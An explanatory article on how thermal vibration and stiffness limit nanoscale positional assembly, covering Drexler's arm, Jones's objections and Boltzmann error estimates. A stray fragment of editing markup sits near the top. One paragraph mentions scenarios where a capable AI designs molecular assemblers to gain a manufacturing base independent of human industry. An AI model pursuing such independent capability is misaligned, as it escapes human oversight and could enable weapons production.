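# Thermal Noise, Brownian Motion and Stiffness Limits on Nanoscale Positional Assembly

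## What positional assembly is and why heat matters to it

Positional assembly is a method of building objects by moving molecular parts to chosen places and joining them there. In most chemistry, molecules mixed in a flask drift at random until some of them collide at a useful angle and react. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, distinguished positional assembly, in which a device carries a part to its place and holds it at the right angle, from self-assembly, in which the part moves at random until it settles into place. Some methods combine the two, as when someone jiggles a pin until it slides into its hole.

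The American engineer Eric Drexler set out in *Nanosystems* (1992) how machines far smaller than a living cell might carry out positional assembly with single molecules. Scientists have disputed the proposal ever since, and heat comes up early in nearly every debate. Heat makes every object above absolute zero vibrate. In a lathe, this vibration is too small to matter, but a machine that places single atoms has to hold its parts steady to within a fraction of an atom's width.

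### The proposed machine

-free notes, not the prose.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
*It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) describes the machine's working part as a robot arm about 100 nanometres long and 30 around (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). The arm has a few million atoms and roughly a hundred moving parts. It runs without lubricant, since at that scale a lubricant molecule would act like grit. It stands in a vacuum, or in a noble gas such as xenon, because the molecule at its tip would react with almost anything else it touched. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, listed Drexler's targets in a review of the field. They include positioning to about 0.1 nm and more than a million operations a second from each device.

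The tool is the molecule at the tip that carries, donates or removes atoms, and the build site is the place where it does so. In the diamond version of the scheme, the build site starts out covered in hydrogen, with one hydrogen atom on each bond that the surface carbon would otherwise leave unused. This capping, called passivation, makes the surface inert, so the arm must first remove some of the hydrogen. It lowers a tool over one chosen hydrogen atom. The tool binds hydrogen very strongly and pulls that atom off, and the arm then does the same to the neighbouring hydrogen atom. Another tool brings a pair of carbon atoms down onto the two exposed bonds. The pair attaches to the surface, its bonds to the tool break, and the arm withdraws. Further tools insert single carbon atoms, or put hydrogen back so that the exposed surface does not rearrange itself.

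Mechanosynthesis is the making or breaking of chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. A molecular assembler would be a nanoscale machine that builds objects this way under program control. Both the assembler and the objects it builds would be made of diamondoid, a stiff, strongly bonded, mostly carbon material with a structure like diamond's.

In mechanosynthesis, pressing and pulling supply the energy that pushes molecules over the barrier to a reaction, rather than random thermal collisions as in a flask. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, calculated the energy at each stage as a tool transfers a carbon pair to a silicon surface, and found that the mechanical work of approach and retreat overcomes every barrier. An assembler therefore doesn't need thermal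 motion to drive its reactions, and its designer would prefer to eliminate it.

Mechanosynthesis has been demonstrated in experiments. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), from the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, reported removing chosen hydrogen atoms by approach alone, without a voltage. Cowie and colleagues (2026) placed carbon pairs at chosen sites with 84 to 97% success. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reported adding carbon to bare silicon and removing single silicon atoms. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote both 2026 papers. But the carbon work was done at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, and the silicon removal at 4 and 77 kelvin. The positioning device was a scanning probe microscope, which images or moves single atoms with a fine probe. No one has yet built the small arm, let alone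 run one at room temperature.

### Distances, bonds and thermal energy

The natural unit for measuring the effects of heat is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. At room temperature it is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.026 electronvolts (eV), a unit chemists often use for the strength of single bonds. The table compares kT with the other relevant quantities. Blue and colleagues calculated the first two bond energies for bonds in their experiments and took the silicon–silicon range from earlier work.

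| Quantity | Size | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between neighbouring hydrogen atoms on a flat diamond face | 0.25 nm | 1.6 bond lengths |
| Carbon–carbon bond length in diamond | 0.154 nm | 1 bond length |
| Positioning precision Drexler aims for | about 0.1 nm | 0.65 bond lengths |
| Carbon–carbon bond holding a carbon pair to its tool | 5.49 eV | 212 kT |
| Silicon–carbon bond between the pair and the surface | 5.18 eV | 200 kT |
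| Silicon–silicon bond | 2.18–2.59 eV | 84–100 kT |
| kT at 300 kelvin (room temperature) | 0.026 eV | 1 kT |
| kT at 77 kelvin | 0.0066 eV | about a quarter |
| kT at 4 kelvin | 0.00034 eV | about 1/75 |

An ordinary carbon–carbon single bond is weaker than the one in the table, at about 3.6 eV, but that is still some 140 times kT at room temperature. The chance that a random fluctuation will reach a given energy falls exponentially as that energy rises above kT, so heat almost never breaks an unstrained bond of this strength at room temperature. In *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology*, the physicist Richard Jones described soft matter, which includes polymers, colloids and liquid crystals, as having typical interaction energies comparable to thermal energies, which is why it bends and rearranges so readily. A diamondoid arm at room temperature would stay in one piece, but heat would still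 move its tip.

How far heat moves an object depends on stiffness, through a rule of classical physics called equipartition. Heat gives any vibration an average potential energy of kT/2 if the restoring force is proportional to the displacement, as in a spring. This average is the same whatever the object's material or size.

Stiffness is the force needed per unit of displacement. A spring that stretches five centimetres under a 100-gram weight has a stiffness of about 20 newtons per metre. Stretching a spring by a distance x stores an energy of k_s x²/2, where k_s is the stiffness, so a stiffer spring stores its average thermal energy of kT/2 at a smaller displacement. For a part held with 20 newtons per metre at room temperature, the positional uncertainty, which is the root-mean-square displacement √(kT/k_s), is about 0.014 nm, or a tenth of a bond length.

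A weak kitchen spring can have a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, but a very small arm has difficulty reaching it. The stretching stiffness of a rod is proportional to its cross-sectional area and inversely proportional to its length, so an arm shrunk ten-million-fold in every dimension becomes ten million times less stiff, while kT stays the same. Thermal displacement is greatest in slender parts. For diamondoid rods 10 nm long, *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives displacements of about 0.01 nm at a width of 1 nm, 0.02 nm at 0.5 nm, and 0.10 nm at 0.3 nm. The displacement of the thinnest rod uses up Drexler's entire 0.1 nm allowance.

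This is why designers prefer diamond. Carbon atoms are light and each can bond strongly to four neighbours, which makes diamond about the stiffest material available. But the whole loop of structure has to be stiff, from the tool back through the arm and its base to the workpiece. Freitas and Merkle insisted on this point, and compared an assembler with a sloppy loop to a person with a tremor trying to repair a wristwatch. Quantum mechanics also adds uncertainty, but thermal vibration matters overwhelmingly more for nanomechanical parts at room temperature, according to the encyclopedia AccessScience.

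### Thermal noise is not quite Brownian motion

People in this debate often use one name for two kinds of random motion. Thermal noise is the vibration of any object above absolute zero. Brownian motion, in its original sense, is the wandering of a small object as molecules of the surrounding fluid strike it.

A free object in a fluid strays further and further because nothing pulls it back. By the standard diffusion formula, a ball 100 nm wide in still water drifts about three micrometres along any given direction in one second, or about thirty times its own width. When an arm is bolted to a base, its tip shakes around a fixed average position, and the arm's stiffness limits how far the tip strays on average.

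Pumping out the surrounding gas stops the collisions but does not reduce the arm's thermal shaking, because the arm still exchanges heat with its mount and its own atoms are still moving. Putting the same arm in still water at the same temperature would not increase the average size of its thermal displacement either. The water would change how quickly the tip moves around, but by equipartition the average size of the displacement depends only on temperature and stiffness. Proponents therefore cannot cite a vacuum as a cure for thermal noise, and critics cannot add molecular bombardment to a mounted part's thermal noise as if it were an extra load. Fluids do cause other problems, especially contamination.

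Physicists use "thermal noise" and "Brownian motion" loosely, which does little harm because the mathematics overlaps. The TU Delft lecture *Noise in Harmonic Oscillators*, for example, has the heading "Brownian Motion of an Oscillator". In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones correctly noted that Brownian motion persists in a vacuum "in the sense of thermal noise". Lay versions are less careful. An interviewer who later restated Jones's challenges, in a passage that appears in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, described the machines' parts as experiencing "intense turbulence at all times", but there is no fluid inside Drexler's machine to be turbulent.

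A commenter in the forum discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* called thermal noise "the vibrational analog of Brownian motion", which is about right. As the same commenter pointed out, scanning probe microscopes routinely position their probes with atomic precision at room temperature, so thermal noise does not always prevent atomic positioning. But a microscope's large, heavy frame helps make it stiff, and a 100 nm arm would need another source of stiffness.

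### The two positions

In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler argued that careful design can give covalent parts a stiffness above 20 newtons per metre, which keeps their thermal displacement at room temperature under 0.014 nm. By his figures, a typical assembly step can tolerate an error of about 0.15 nm, and heat would have to supply more than 50 kT at once to push a part that far. He cited the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by positioning molecular building blocks in a programmed order, as proof that the basic operations are possible. He chose stiff parts partly because he could calculate their behaviour with some confidence. A small error in the modelled forces hardly changes a rigid lattice, whereas protein folding depends on delicately balanced energies. He conceded that stiff covalent structures will be among the hardest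 things to make, and his calculations concern whether the machine would work once it existed.

Jones does not think the proposal breaks any physical law. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he wrote that its proponents underestimate how hard it will be at the nanoscale to achieve close tolerances despite the shaking, and to slide surfaces past one another without sticking or excessive friction. He argued that living cells succeed because their soft machines exploit these same effects, while rigid machinery works against them. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he called *Nanosystems* a carefully written book without obvious errors, but objected that many vital components remain "black boxes". He accepted Drexler's method for analysing noise and his result that the tip of a positioning arm can hold still to within an atomic diameter, but doubted that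 this is enough, because a machine has many parts bearing on one another and their supports will be "just as wobbly".

Drexler and Jones agree on the equation and on its result for a single arm, but they disagree about how much one favorable result tells us about a complete machine. They also disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Jones's article in *Physics World* criticizes the idea of a robotic submarine in the bloodstream, and he has said that the difficulties will be worst for devices in ambient conditions, whereas Drexler's factory works in a sealed and very clean interior. Sealing prevents bombardment by surrounding molecules, but it doesn't reduce friction or stop surfaces from rearranging.

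Proponents have replied that Jones's points are "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers", in a letter reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group working towards diamondoid manufacturing, has kept its own list of unsolved problems since 2001 and has added his to it. The two sides largely agree on what the problems are but disagree about how serious they are. Official reviews have not settled the disagreement. According to Open Philanthropy, a US National Academy of Sciences report identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable forecast, and a Royal Society report found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines are possible.

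The dispute bears on AI risk because in some scenarios a highly capable AI designs assemblers and so gains a manufacturing base that doesn't depend on human industry. Open Philanthropy worried about cheap, rapid weapons production, regardless of who owns the machines. AI can already do some of the positioning. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules. A more capable AI would still have to design for the same thermal energy, kT.

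### Questions to put to a proposed design

1. How far does heat move the tool from its intended position, once the calculation includes the arm, its mountings and everything else between the tool and the build site?
2. How often will a displacement of that size put an atom in the wrong place, and how many misplaced atoms can the product stand?
3. Will the surfaces keep the shape the designer drew, or will they rearrange, stick to each other or pick up stray molecules that arrive with the raw materials?
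4. How much heat do the moving parts generate, and where does it go? A machine that warms up also shakes more, which reopens the first question.
5. Could a soft machine that makes use of Brownian motion do the same job with less trouble?
6. Which of the required steps has anyone carried out, at what temperature and with what rate of success?
7. What builds the first machine, given that the obvious tool for making a molecular arm is another molecular arm, and how long would that take?

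## Calculating how far a tool tip shakes

Calculating how far heat moves a tool takes one short formula and a complete list of everything in the machine that can bend. People seldom get the formula wrong. They more often leave something off the list, which matters because one soft part can add more to the tool's motion than all the stiff parts together.

### From stiffness to distance

Treat the tool tip as a weight on a spring of stiffness k_s. Boltzmann's law, the basic rule of statistical physics, makes the probability of finding the tip in a state of energy E proportional to e^(−E/kT). Pulling the tip a distance x from its resting place takes an energy of k_s x²/2, so the probability of finding it at x is proportional to e^(−k_s x²/2kT). As a function of x, this is a bell curve. A bell curve with standard deviation σ has the form e^(−x²/2σ²), and the two exponents match when

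σ² = kT/k_s

Equipartition gave the same rule, but the bell curve also shows how often the tip strays by any given distance. The tip's mass doesn't appear in either, so a heavier tip swings just as far, though more slowly.

| Stiffness | Something about that stiff | σ at 300 K | σ at 77 K | σ at 4 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N/m | Two atoms in contact without a bond | 0.20 nm | 0.10 nm | 0.024 nm |
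| 1 N/m | Diamond rod 10 nm long and 1.6 nm wide, pushed sideways at its free end | 0.064 nm | 0.033 nm | 0.0074 nm |
| 10 N/m | Typical nanometre-scale diamondoid part | 0.020 nm | 0.010 nm | 0.0024 nm |
| 25 N/m | Drexler's positioning arm | 0.013 nm | 0.0065 nm | 0.0015 nm |

The soft parts of a nanoscale machine are its long thin parts and the surfaces that touch without bonding, rather than its strong bonds. Freitas puts the stiffness of a covalent bond at about 30 N/m against bending and 400 N/m against stretching, and that of a solid diamondoid block one nanometre on a side at about 1,000 N/m. Such a block would shake by only 0.002 nm. Two atoms that merely touch would shift by more than a carbon–carbon bond length at room temperature, and a bearing is stiff only because thousands of these weak contacts act side by side.

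### Cooling, and where quantum mechanics takes over

Cooling is a fairly weak remedy because σ is proportional to the square root of the temperature. Going from room temperature to liquid nitrogen temperature (77 K) halves the shaking, as would making everything four times stiffer. Liquid helium (4 K) cuts it to about a ninth. For the same reason, moderate overheating is tolerable, at least as far as vibration goes, since a machine at 400 K shakes about 15% more than one at 300 K.

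The classical formula has σ falling to nothing at absolute zero, which doesn't happen, because quantum mechanics leaves every vibration with a minimum energy called zero-point energy. The full expression for a weight on a spring is

σ² = (ħω/2k_s) × coth(ħω/2kT)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, and ω is the natural frequency in radians per second, equal to √(k_s/m) for a mass m. At high temperature this turns back into kT/k_s. At low temperature it levels off at ħω/2k_s, however cold the machine gets. The changeover comes at roughly the temperature where kT equals ħω/2. Mass now matters, and light parts leave the classical regime long before heavy ones do.

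Drexler's whole arm has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁹ kilograms, according to Freitas. With a stiffness of 25 N/m, an object of that mass sways around five billion times a second, and quantum effects dominate only below about 0.1 K, so every figure in the table holds for the arm.

The last atom on the tool behaves differently. Take one carbon atom with a sideways stiffness of 6 N/m, which is about right for a slender tool. Its changeover temperature is near 66 K. It shakes by 0.026 nm at room temperature, 0.015 nm in liquid nitrogen and 0.012 nm in liquid helium, where the classical formula would have given 0.003 nm. So most of the benefit of cooling a tool like this has already arrived at 77 K. (The estimate exaggerates a little, because the atom's neighbours move with it and add to the effective mass.)

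Freitas reports that, at human body temperature, the classical formula is within about 10% of the quantum one for any part that shakes by 0.01 nm or more. Most parts of concern shake at least that much. A carbon atom stretching a single carbon–carbon bond shakes less. Freitas estimated its zero-point amplitude at 0.015 nm, which is too large by a factor of about two and a half because the calculation puts a frequency in radians per second into a formula that needs cycles per second. The corrected amplitude is about 0.006 nm, so the error made the proponents' case look slightly worse than it is.

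Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, reviewed Drexler's chapter on positional uncertainty section by section. He found no arithmetic mistakes in its treatment of bending rods and agreed that quantum effects are minor for rods of a nanometre or more. He objected to words such as "adequately", which Drexler used to describe the spring approximation instead of giving a numerical bound. Overall, he thought friction was a bigger concern than vibration.

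### How stiff is an arm?

The simplest model of an arm is a cantilever, a rod with one end in a wall and the other end free. Its stiffness against a sideways push on the free end is

k_s = 3EI/L³

Here L is the length and E is Young's modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists stretching (about 1,050 gigapascals, or GPa, for diamond). The term I describes the cross-section and equals πd⁴/64 for a round rod of diameter d. When a rod bends, the material on the outside of the curve stretches and the material on the inside is compressed. Material farther from the centre line deforms more and also has more leverage, so stiffness grows with the fourth power of the diameter. Doubling a rod's diameter makes it sixteen times stiffer, while doubling its length reduces its stiffness to one eighth.

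A solid diamond rod 100 nm long and 30 nm wide has a stiffness of about 125 N/m, which gives a σ of 0.006 nm at room temperature. The same rod made from a material with a modulus of 3 GPa, roughly that of a hard plastic, has a stiffness of 0.36 N/m and a σ of 0.11 nm. That slightly exceeds Drexler's 0.1 nm target, even without counting any motion from joints or the tool.

These numbers are for a rod much longer than it is wide, but the arm is only about three times as long as it is wide. In a rod that short, the layers of material also slide slightly past one another, an effect called shear. Including shear lowers the diamond rod's stiffness to about 120 N/m, a change that hardly matters here.

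The direction of the motion matters more. Along its length, the same diamond rod has a stiffness of EA/L, where A is the cross-sectional area, or about 7,400 N/m. This is about sixty times its sideways stiffness, so nearly all the motion at the tip is sideways. It isn't always clear which direction a published figure refers to. For example, the 0.01 nm that Freitas gives for a diamondoid rod 10 nm long and 1 nm wide is close to what the stretching formula gives. If one end of that rod were free to swing, it would move sideways by about 0.16 nm, so a designer who used the smaller figure would underestimate the motion by a factor of about sixteen.

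Bending stiffness, like stretching stiffness, falls with size. If every dimension shrinks tenfold, I falls by a factor of 10,000 and L³ by a factor of 1,000, so the stiffness falls tenfold. A diamond rod 10 nm long and 3 nm wide therefore has a stiffness of about 12.5 N/m and a σ of 0.018 nm. Its tip shakes √10 times as far as that of a rod ten times larger, while the atoms are the same size. Freitas and Merkle listed lost stiffness among the limits on shrinking one of their assembler designs, but treated it as milder than the errors in detecting control signals, which rise exponentially as that device gets smaller.

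A designer can also run the calculation backwards, starting with how much misplacement a reaction can tolerate and working out the stiffness the machine needs at a given temperature, and from that its size. Merkle (1997), in *A proposed metabolism for a hydrocarbon assembler*, observed that specifying room temperature largely determines the size of the device. This kind of reasoning led to the 100 nm arm in Drexler's proposal. A much smaller arm would shake too much, and a much larger one would be slower and heavier without adding any accuracy that the chemistry needs.

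### Drexler's jointed arm

The arm in *Nanosystems* has joints because a solid rod couldn't move its tip to different positions. Freitas describes the arm as a rough cylinder about 35 nm across that extends from 90 to 100 nm in length. A drive shaft 1.5 nm thick spins quickly and turns a gear, which slowly screws a telescoping section in the middle in or out. Two pairs of tilted rotary joints, one pair below the telescoping section and one above it, swing the tip around under the control of worm drives. Clutches connect and disconnect the shafts. Each shaft turns through a known number of rotations between locked positions, so the controller can track the arm's position by counting them. A channel 7 nm wide runs up the middle to deliver fresh tools to the tip.

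Freitas and Merkle give the arm's width as 30 nm. They counted 49 parts and about 4 million atoms, excluding the base, and allowed about 10 million atoms for an arm with its supports.

The arm's stiffness is about 25 N/m, a fifth that of a solid diamond rod 100 nm long and 30 nm wide. Most of the loss must come from the joints, the gearing and the gaps between moving parts. The channel contributes little, because material near the centre line barely resists bending, and a 7 nm hole through a 30 nm rod reduces its stiffness by about 0.3%. The lower stiffness raises σ only from 0.006 to 0.013 nm, because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of stiffness.

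The thin drive shafts add very little to the tip's shaking. Heat alone would twist a diamond shaft 1.5 nm thick and 100 nm long back and forth by about two degrees. But the shaft has to make about 700 turns to rotate the telescoping segment once, and that rotation moves the segment only 0.5 nm. Two degrees of twist therefore shifts the tip by a few millionths of a nanometre. High gear ratios suppress noise from the drive, but they don't reduce bending further up the arm.

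A force of one nanonewton at the tip also bends the arm, moving the tip by 0.04 nm, three times the thermal σ. If the force is the same every time, the controller can adjust its target position to compensate, which it can't do for thermal noise.

### Adding up everything that bends

A force on the tool passes through the tool, then the arm, then the base, and each of them gives way a little. The displacements add, so the quantities to add up are the reciprocals of the stiffnesses, called compliances:

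1/k_total = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + 1/k₃ + …

The thermal σ² values add in the same way because each is kT times a compliance, and the whole assembly is always softer than its softest part.

Inui (2023), in *Statistical analysis of coupled oscillations with a single fixed endpoint*, provides an independent check of the series rule. He showed that in a row of equal weights joined by springs, with one end attached to a wall, a weight's mean squared displacement is proportional to the number of springs between it and the wall. The series rule gives the same result, because it adds the compliances of all ten springs between the tenth weight and the wall. Inui also simulated graphene sheets and carbon nanotubes, in which the forces between atoms are not perfectly spring-like, and found a similar increase.

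The softest part of Drexler's arm is probably the tool. The tool that pulls hydrogen off a surface is flexible because it has to be long and thin to reach a single atom without bumping into its neighbours. Merkle quoted an estimate from *Nanosystems* of about 6 N/m for the sideways stiffness at the tool's last carbon atom, and noted that a tool, unlike an arm, can't be made larger to stiffen it. At that stiffness the tip shakes by 0.026 nm at room temperature, even if the arm is improved. Drexler suggested adding structure to support the tool's flexible base, and one such design had an estimated stiffness of 65 N/m.

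| What the calculation includes | Total stiffness | σ at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Arm alone (25 N/m) | 25 N/m | 0.013 nm |
| Arm and slender tool (6 N/m) | 4.8 N/m | 0.029 nm |
| Perfectly rigid arm and slender tool | 6 N/m | 0.026 nm |
| Arm and braced tool (65 N/m) | 18 N/m | 0.015 nm |
| Arm, slender tool, and a mounting and workpiece of 25 N/m each | 3.5 N/m | 0.034 nm |
| Arm, slender tool and a free-standing diamond post 20 nm tall and 2 nm wide as the workpiece | 0.29 N/m | 0.12 nm |

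The slender tool accounts for about four-fifths of σ², and the arm for the rest. Replacing the arm with a perfectly rigid one would reduce σ only from 0.029 to 0.026 nm. Bracing the tool would almost halve σ, so the stiffness of a proposed assembler's tool matters more than that of its arm.

Designers most easily overlook the last row. The object under construction is also part of the loop, and a half-built object can be much floppier than the machine building it. A thin post standing on its own shakes by about 0.12 nm no matter how good the arm is. The order of assembly would have to keep thin features braced until their neighbours are in place.

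Simulation supports bracing. Peng and colleagues (2006), in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, simulated a carbon-placing tool and its handle at 80 K and 300 K. Adding a crossbar along the assembly's most flexible direction halved the uncertainty in the carbon pair's position. Halving σ takes a fourfold increase in stiffness, which here came from a single crossbar.

Bracing works because supports that act side by side add their stiffnesses rather than their compliances. The same principle favours the Stewart platform, in which six struts of adjustable length run from a base to a plate that carries the tool, and share the load. For a given mass, it is stiffer than an arm but can't reach as far. Freitas and Merkle chose two such platforms for their assembler design. *Nanosystems* also discusses self-aligning tips, which would allow a more flexible manipulator because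 contact with the workpiece helps hold the tip in position.

The series rule also gives the stiffness that the arm's joints would need. If a solid rod has a stiffness of 125 N/m and the finished arm has 25 N/m, all the joints and gearing together must behave like one spring of about 31 N/m. If there are ten joints between the base and the tip, which is a guess, each must supply about 310 N/m. A bearing 30 nm across and 5 nm deep has about 7,500 atoms on its inner face, and if half of them carry the load at 0.1 N/m each, the bearing supplies about 375 N/m. Drexler's figure of 25 N/m is therefore believable, though with little margin, provided that the bearing surfaces keep their designed shape.

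### Jones's objection about tolerances

Jones accepts the calculation for the tip, but he has objections about the rest of the machine, including its mountings. On Soft Machines he argued that every part constantly flexes and changes size, so the parts fit together much more loosely than it looks in the drawing, and even diamond may not be stiff enough to prevent this. In his view, proponents' simulations make the problem look smaller than it is because the software holds the structures at fixed points.

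The series rule answers a good part of the complaint about mountings, because a shaking mount is one more spring in the chain. If the mounting and the workpiece are each only as stiff as the arm, σ rises from 0.029 to 0.034 nm, which is unwelcome but tolerable. The mounting would have to be as soft as 1.6 N/m to double the original σ. A base several times wider than the arm should be far stiffer than that if it is solid diamondoid, but a thin-walled shell might not be, so designers have to check. Freitas and Merkle did so for their assembler, where forces inside the device push on its walls. They estimated these forces at up to about 0.06 nanonewtons from the transport of materials, 0.57 from a stroke of the acoustic power supply, and nearly 18 from the most violent chemical step. Across a support of 25 N/m, 18 nanonewtons would cause a shift of 0.7 nm, far more than any thermal vibration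 in the table.

Jones also doubts that holding the tip still to within an atomic diameter is enough, and his argument is stronger here. The standard has to come from the particular job, and an atomic diameter, about 0.3 nm, is a very generous one. Peng and colleagues found that when their tool fits a carbon pair between two pairs already on the surface, it can be off by at most 0.03 nm in the tightest direction. Drexler's arm with a slender tool has a σ of 0.029 nm, about a tenth of an atomic diameter, yet it would still miss that tolerance about a third of the time if the tool were as flexible in that direction. The arm does much better with the braced tool, though a reaction with a looser tolerance wouldn't need the improvement.

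Other parts of the machine tolerate different amounts of shaking. The electrostatic motor in *Nanosystems* passes charge by electron tunnelling across a small gap, and Jones singled it out because the current depends exponentially on the width of the gap, falling roughly tenfold for every extra 0.1 nm. If the gap shook by 0.02 nm, the current would routinely be 60% too high or nearly 40% too low, and at 0.05 nm it would be off by a factor of three. Gears tolerate more shaking. A gear with teeth 1 nm high can rattle by 0.03 nm without slipping, because it slips only if a tooth jumps over its neighbour. One reader of Jones's post proposed designing a diamondoid clock, to see whether it would shake apart and whether the minute and hour hands would keep their ratio. This would be a good test of gearing, but we would learn little from it about motors with tunnelling gaps.

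Jones also asked for molecular dynamics simulations, which follow every atom step by step. The simulations would model a fairly complex machine at its working temperature, with both the mechanism and its mounting free to shake. Existing simulations partly meet this request.

- *Molecular mechanics and molecular dynamics analysis of Drexler-Merkle gears and neon pump* (1998), from Caltech, modelled two planetary gears and a pump, with up to 10,000 atoms. Drexler's arm has four hundred times as many.
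- At NASA's Ames Research Center, the team behind *The Molecular Dynamics of Carbon Nanotube Gears in He and Ne Atomspheres* found that gears based on carbon nanotubes work well in a vacuum below 1,000 K. That is a wide margin over room temperature for a small mechanism.
- The software company Nanorex simulated a differential gear, the type that lets two shafts turn at different speeds. According to Foresight Institute's *Differential gear simulated, Drexler joins Nanorex*, the gear reached 60 billion turns a second in 65 picoseconds, and the run ended before it got to full speed. A 100 nm arm needs about 200 picoseconds for a single sway, so a run that short would miss the slow, wide motions that matter most in a large machine. Jones thought the Nanorex simulations showed the wobbling "very clearly".
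- *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017) covers a diamond rotor on two molecular joints at 300 K, with all the thermal motion in and around the rotor and the long-range forces between it and its housing. The housing is stationary, however, which leaves out the shaking mount that Jones asked about.

These results make it hard to argue that heat stops small stiff mechanisms from turning, but they don't measure how well a part at one end of a large machine stays aligned with a part at the other. Proponents have tended to answer the general objection with more evidence about tips. When the critic Martin Moskovits wrote that a nanorobot's limbs would jitter too much for accurate work, Merkle replied with a letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology debate*, that cited *Nanosystems*, a design study of positioning devices, and the simulations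 by Peng and colleagues. That is a fair reply to a claim about limbs, but Jones, who had already considered and welcomed the work by Peng and colleagues, said it didn't address thermal noise in complex mechanisms.

Present-day computers can easily follow four million atoms for several nanoseconds. But Drexler drew the arm as solid shapes with estimated stiffnesses, and a simulation would first need a position for each atom. Until someone works those out and lets the base shake too, the estimate for the whole machine rests on the series rule. The rule is reliable for parts that behave like springs, but Rintamaki would not take it for granted that nanomechanical systems are linear and elastic.

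### Common mistakes

A reader checking a proposed design can catch most errors by looking for a few habits.

- Leaving out the joints, which more than double σ for Drexler's arm. The tool and the workpiece go missing just as often.
- Adding the σ values directly. The arm's 0.013 nm and the tool's 0.026 nm combine to 0.029 nm, not 0.039, because it is the squares that add. Critics who simply add up the shaking of every part overstate the total.
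- Forgetting that σ refers to one direction. A tip with a σ of 0.029 nm both left to right and front to back has a root-mean-square distance from its target of 0.041 nm.
- Treating σ as a maximum. In any one direction the tip is farther than σ from its intended position about a third of the time, and farther than 2σ about 5% of the time. The bell curve has no edge, and the rare wide swings are the ones that put atoms in the wrong place.
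- Confusing step size with precision. Freitas says that the telescoping section of Drexler's arm can move in steps of about 0.001 nm. The tip shakes by more than ten times that. Fine steps let the controller centre the tip accurately, and the tip then shakes around that centre as before.
- Assuming that the tool has only one resting shape. The formula covers vibration around a single position, but a flexible molecule can flip from one shape to another and stay there. In a discussion of a real tool, Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) explains that a "rigid" core should ideally have no freedom to rotate, twist or change its conformation, so that nobody has to search for any part of it. Stiffness in newtons per metre doesn't capture this. In the recent laboratory work, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a rigid central structure constrains the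 tool molecules' orientation, but some still land in the wrong configuration and the experimenters have to pick out the usable ones.
- Assuming that averaging over time removes the noise. Averaging does help with measurement. Freitas notes that scanning tunnelling microscopes have resolved 0.002 nm, and a slow measurement can do this because it takes in a great many vibrations. A chemical reaction gets no such average. A bond typically forms or breaks in about a picosecond, during which a swaying arm hardly moves, so the reaction happens wherever the tip is at that moment. Active correction would need a sensor and a motor that respond within a small fraction of the arm's 200-picosecond sway. Holding the tool over the site for longer makes a stray reaction more likely, if anything. At a million operations a second the arm already sways about 5,000 times during each one, and every extra sway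 is another chance of an unusually wide swing.

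## Turning vibration into a rate of misplaced atoms

Most of a tool's vibration does no harm. An atom that arrives a few hundredths of a nanometre off target usually still forms the intended bond, which then pulls it into the correct position. Ward's World's *Nanotechnology* likens this to digital electronics, in which each result is either right or clearly wrong, with nothing stable in between. An error happens when the tool swings far enough for the atom to bond somewhere else. The average displacement σ matters mainly because it determines how often such swings occur, and a small change in σ can change the error rate by a factor of thousands or millions.

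### The Boltzmann estimate

For a tip on a spring, the chance of finding it at a distance d from its target, relative to the chance of finding it exactly on target, is the Boltzmann factor

exp(−k_s d²/2kT)

If the tip is equally flexible in both sideways directions, this is also the fraction of time it spends more than d from the target.

Let d be 0.154 nm, the length of a carbon–carbon bond, at 300 K. With a stiffness of 1 N/m, pushing the tip that far takes 2.9 kT, and the factor is about 0.06. At 10 N/m, the factor is 4 × 10⁻¹³. Making the machine ten times stiffer therefore cuts σ by a factor of about three but makes swings this large more than a hundred billion times less likely.

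A tool that strays by less than a bond length may still misplace an atom. If two equally reactive sites are one bond length apart, an atom that passes the halfway point between them will probably bond to the wrong one.

| Total stiffness | Example | Error if trouble starts at 0.154 nm | Error if trouble starts at 0.077 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N/m | Thin diamond rod | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 4.8 N/m | Drexler's arm with a slender tool | 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 |
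| 10 N/m | Typical nanometre-scale diamondoid part | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 18 N/m | Drexler's arm with a braced tool | 4 × 10⁻²³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25 N/m | Drexler's arm alone | 8 × 10⁻³² | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Halving the threshold has the same effect on the error rate as making the machine four times softer, because d is squared in the formula. Starting from 10 N/m and 0.154 nm, halving the threshold raises the error rate two-billion-fold. A 10% smaller threshold makes errors about 230 times more common, and a 10% loss of stiffness makes them about 17 times more common. Two estimates for the same machine can therefore differ by nine orders of magnitude because they use different thresholds. Anyone who quotes an error rate from this formula should also give the threshold and a chemical reason for choosing it.

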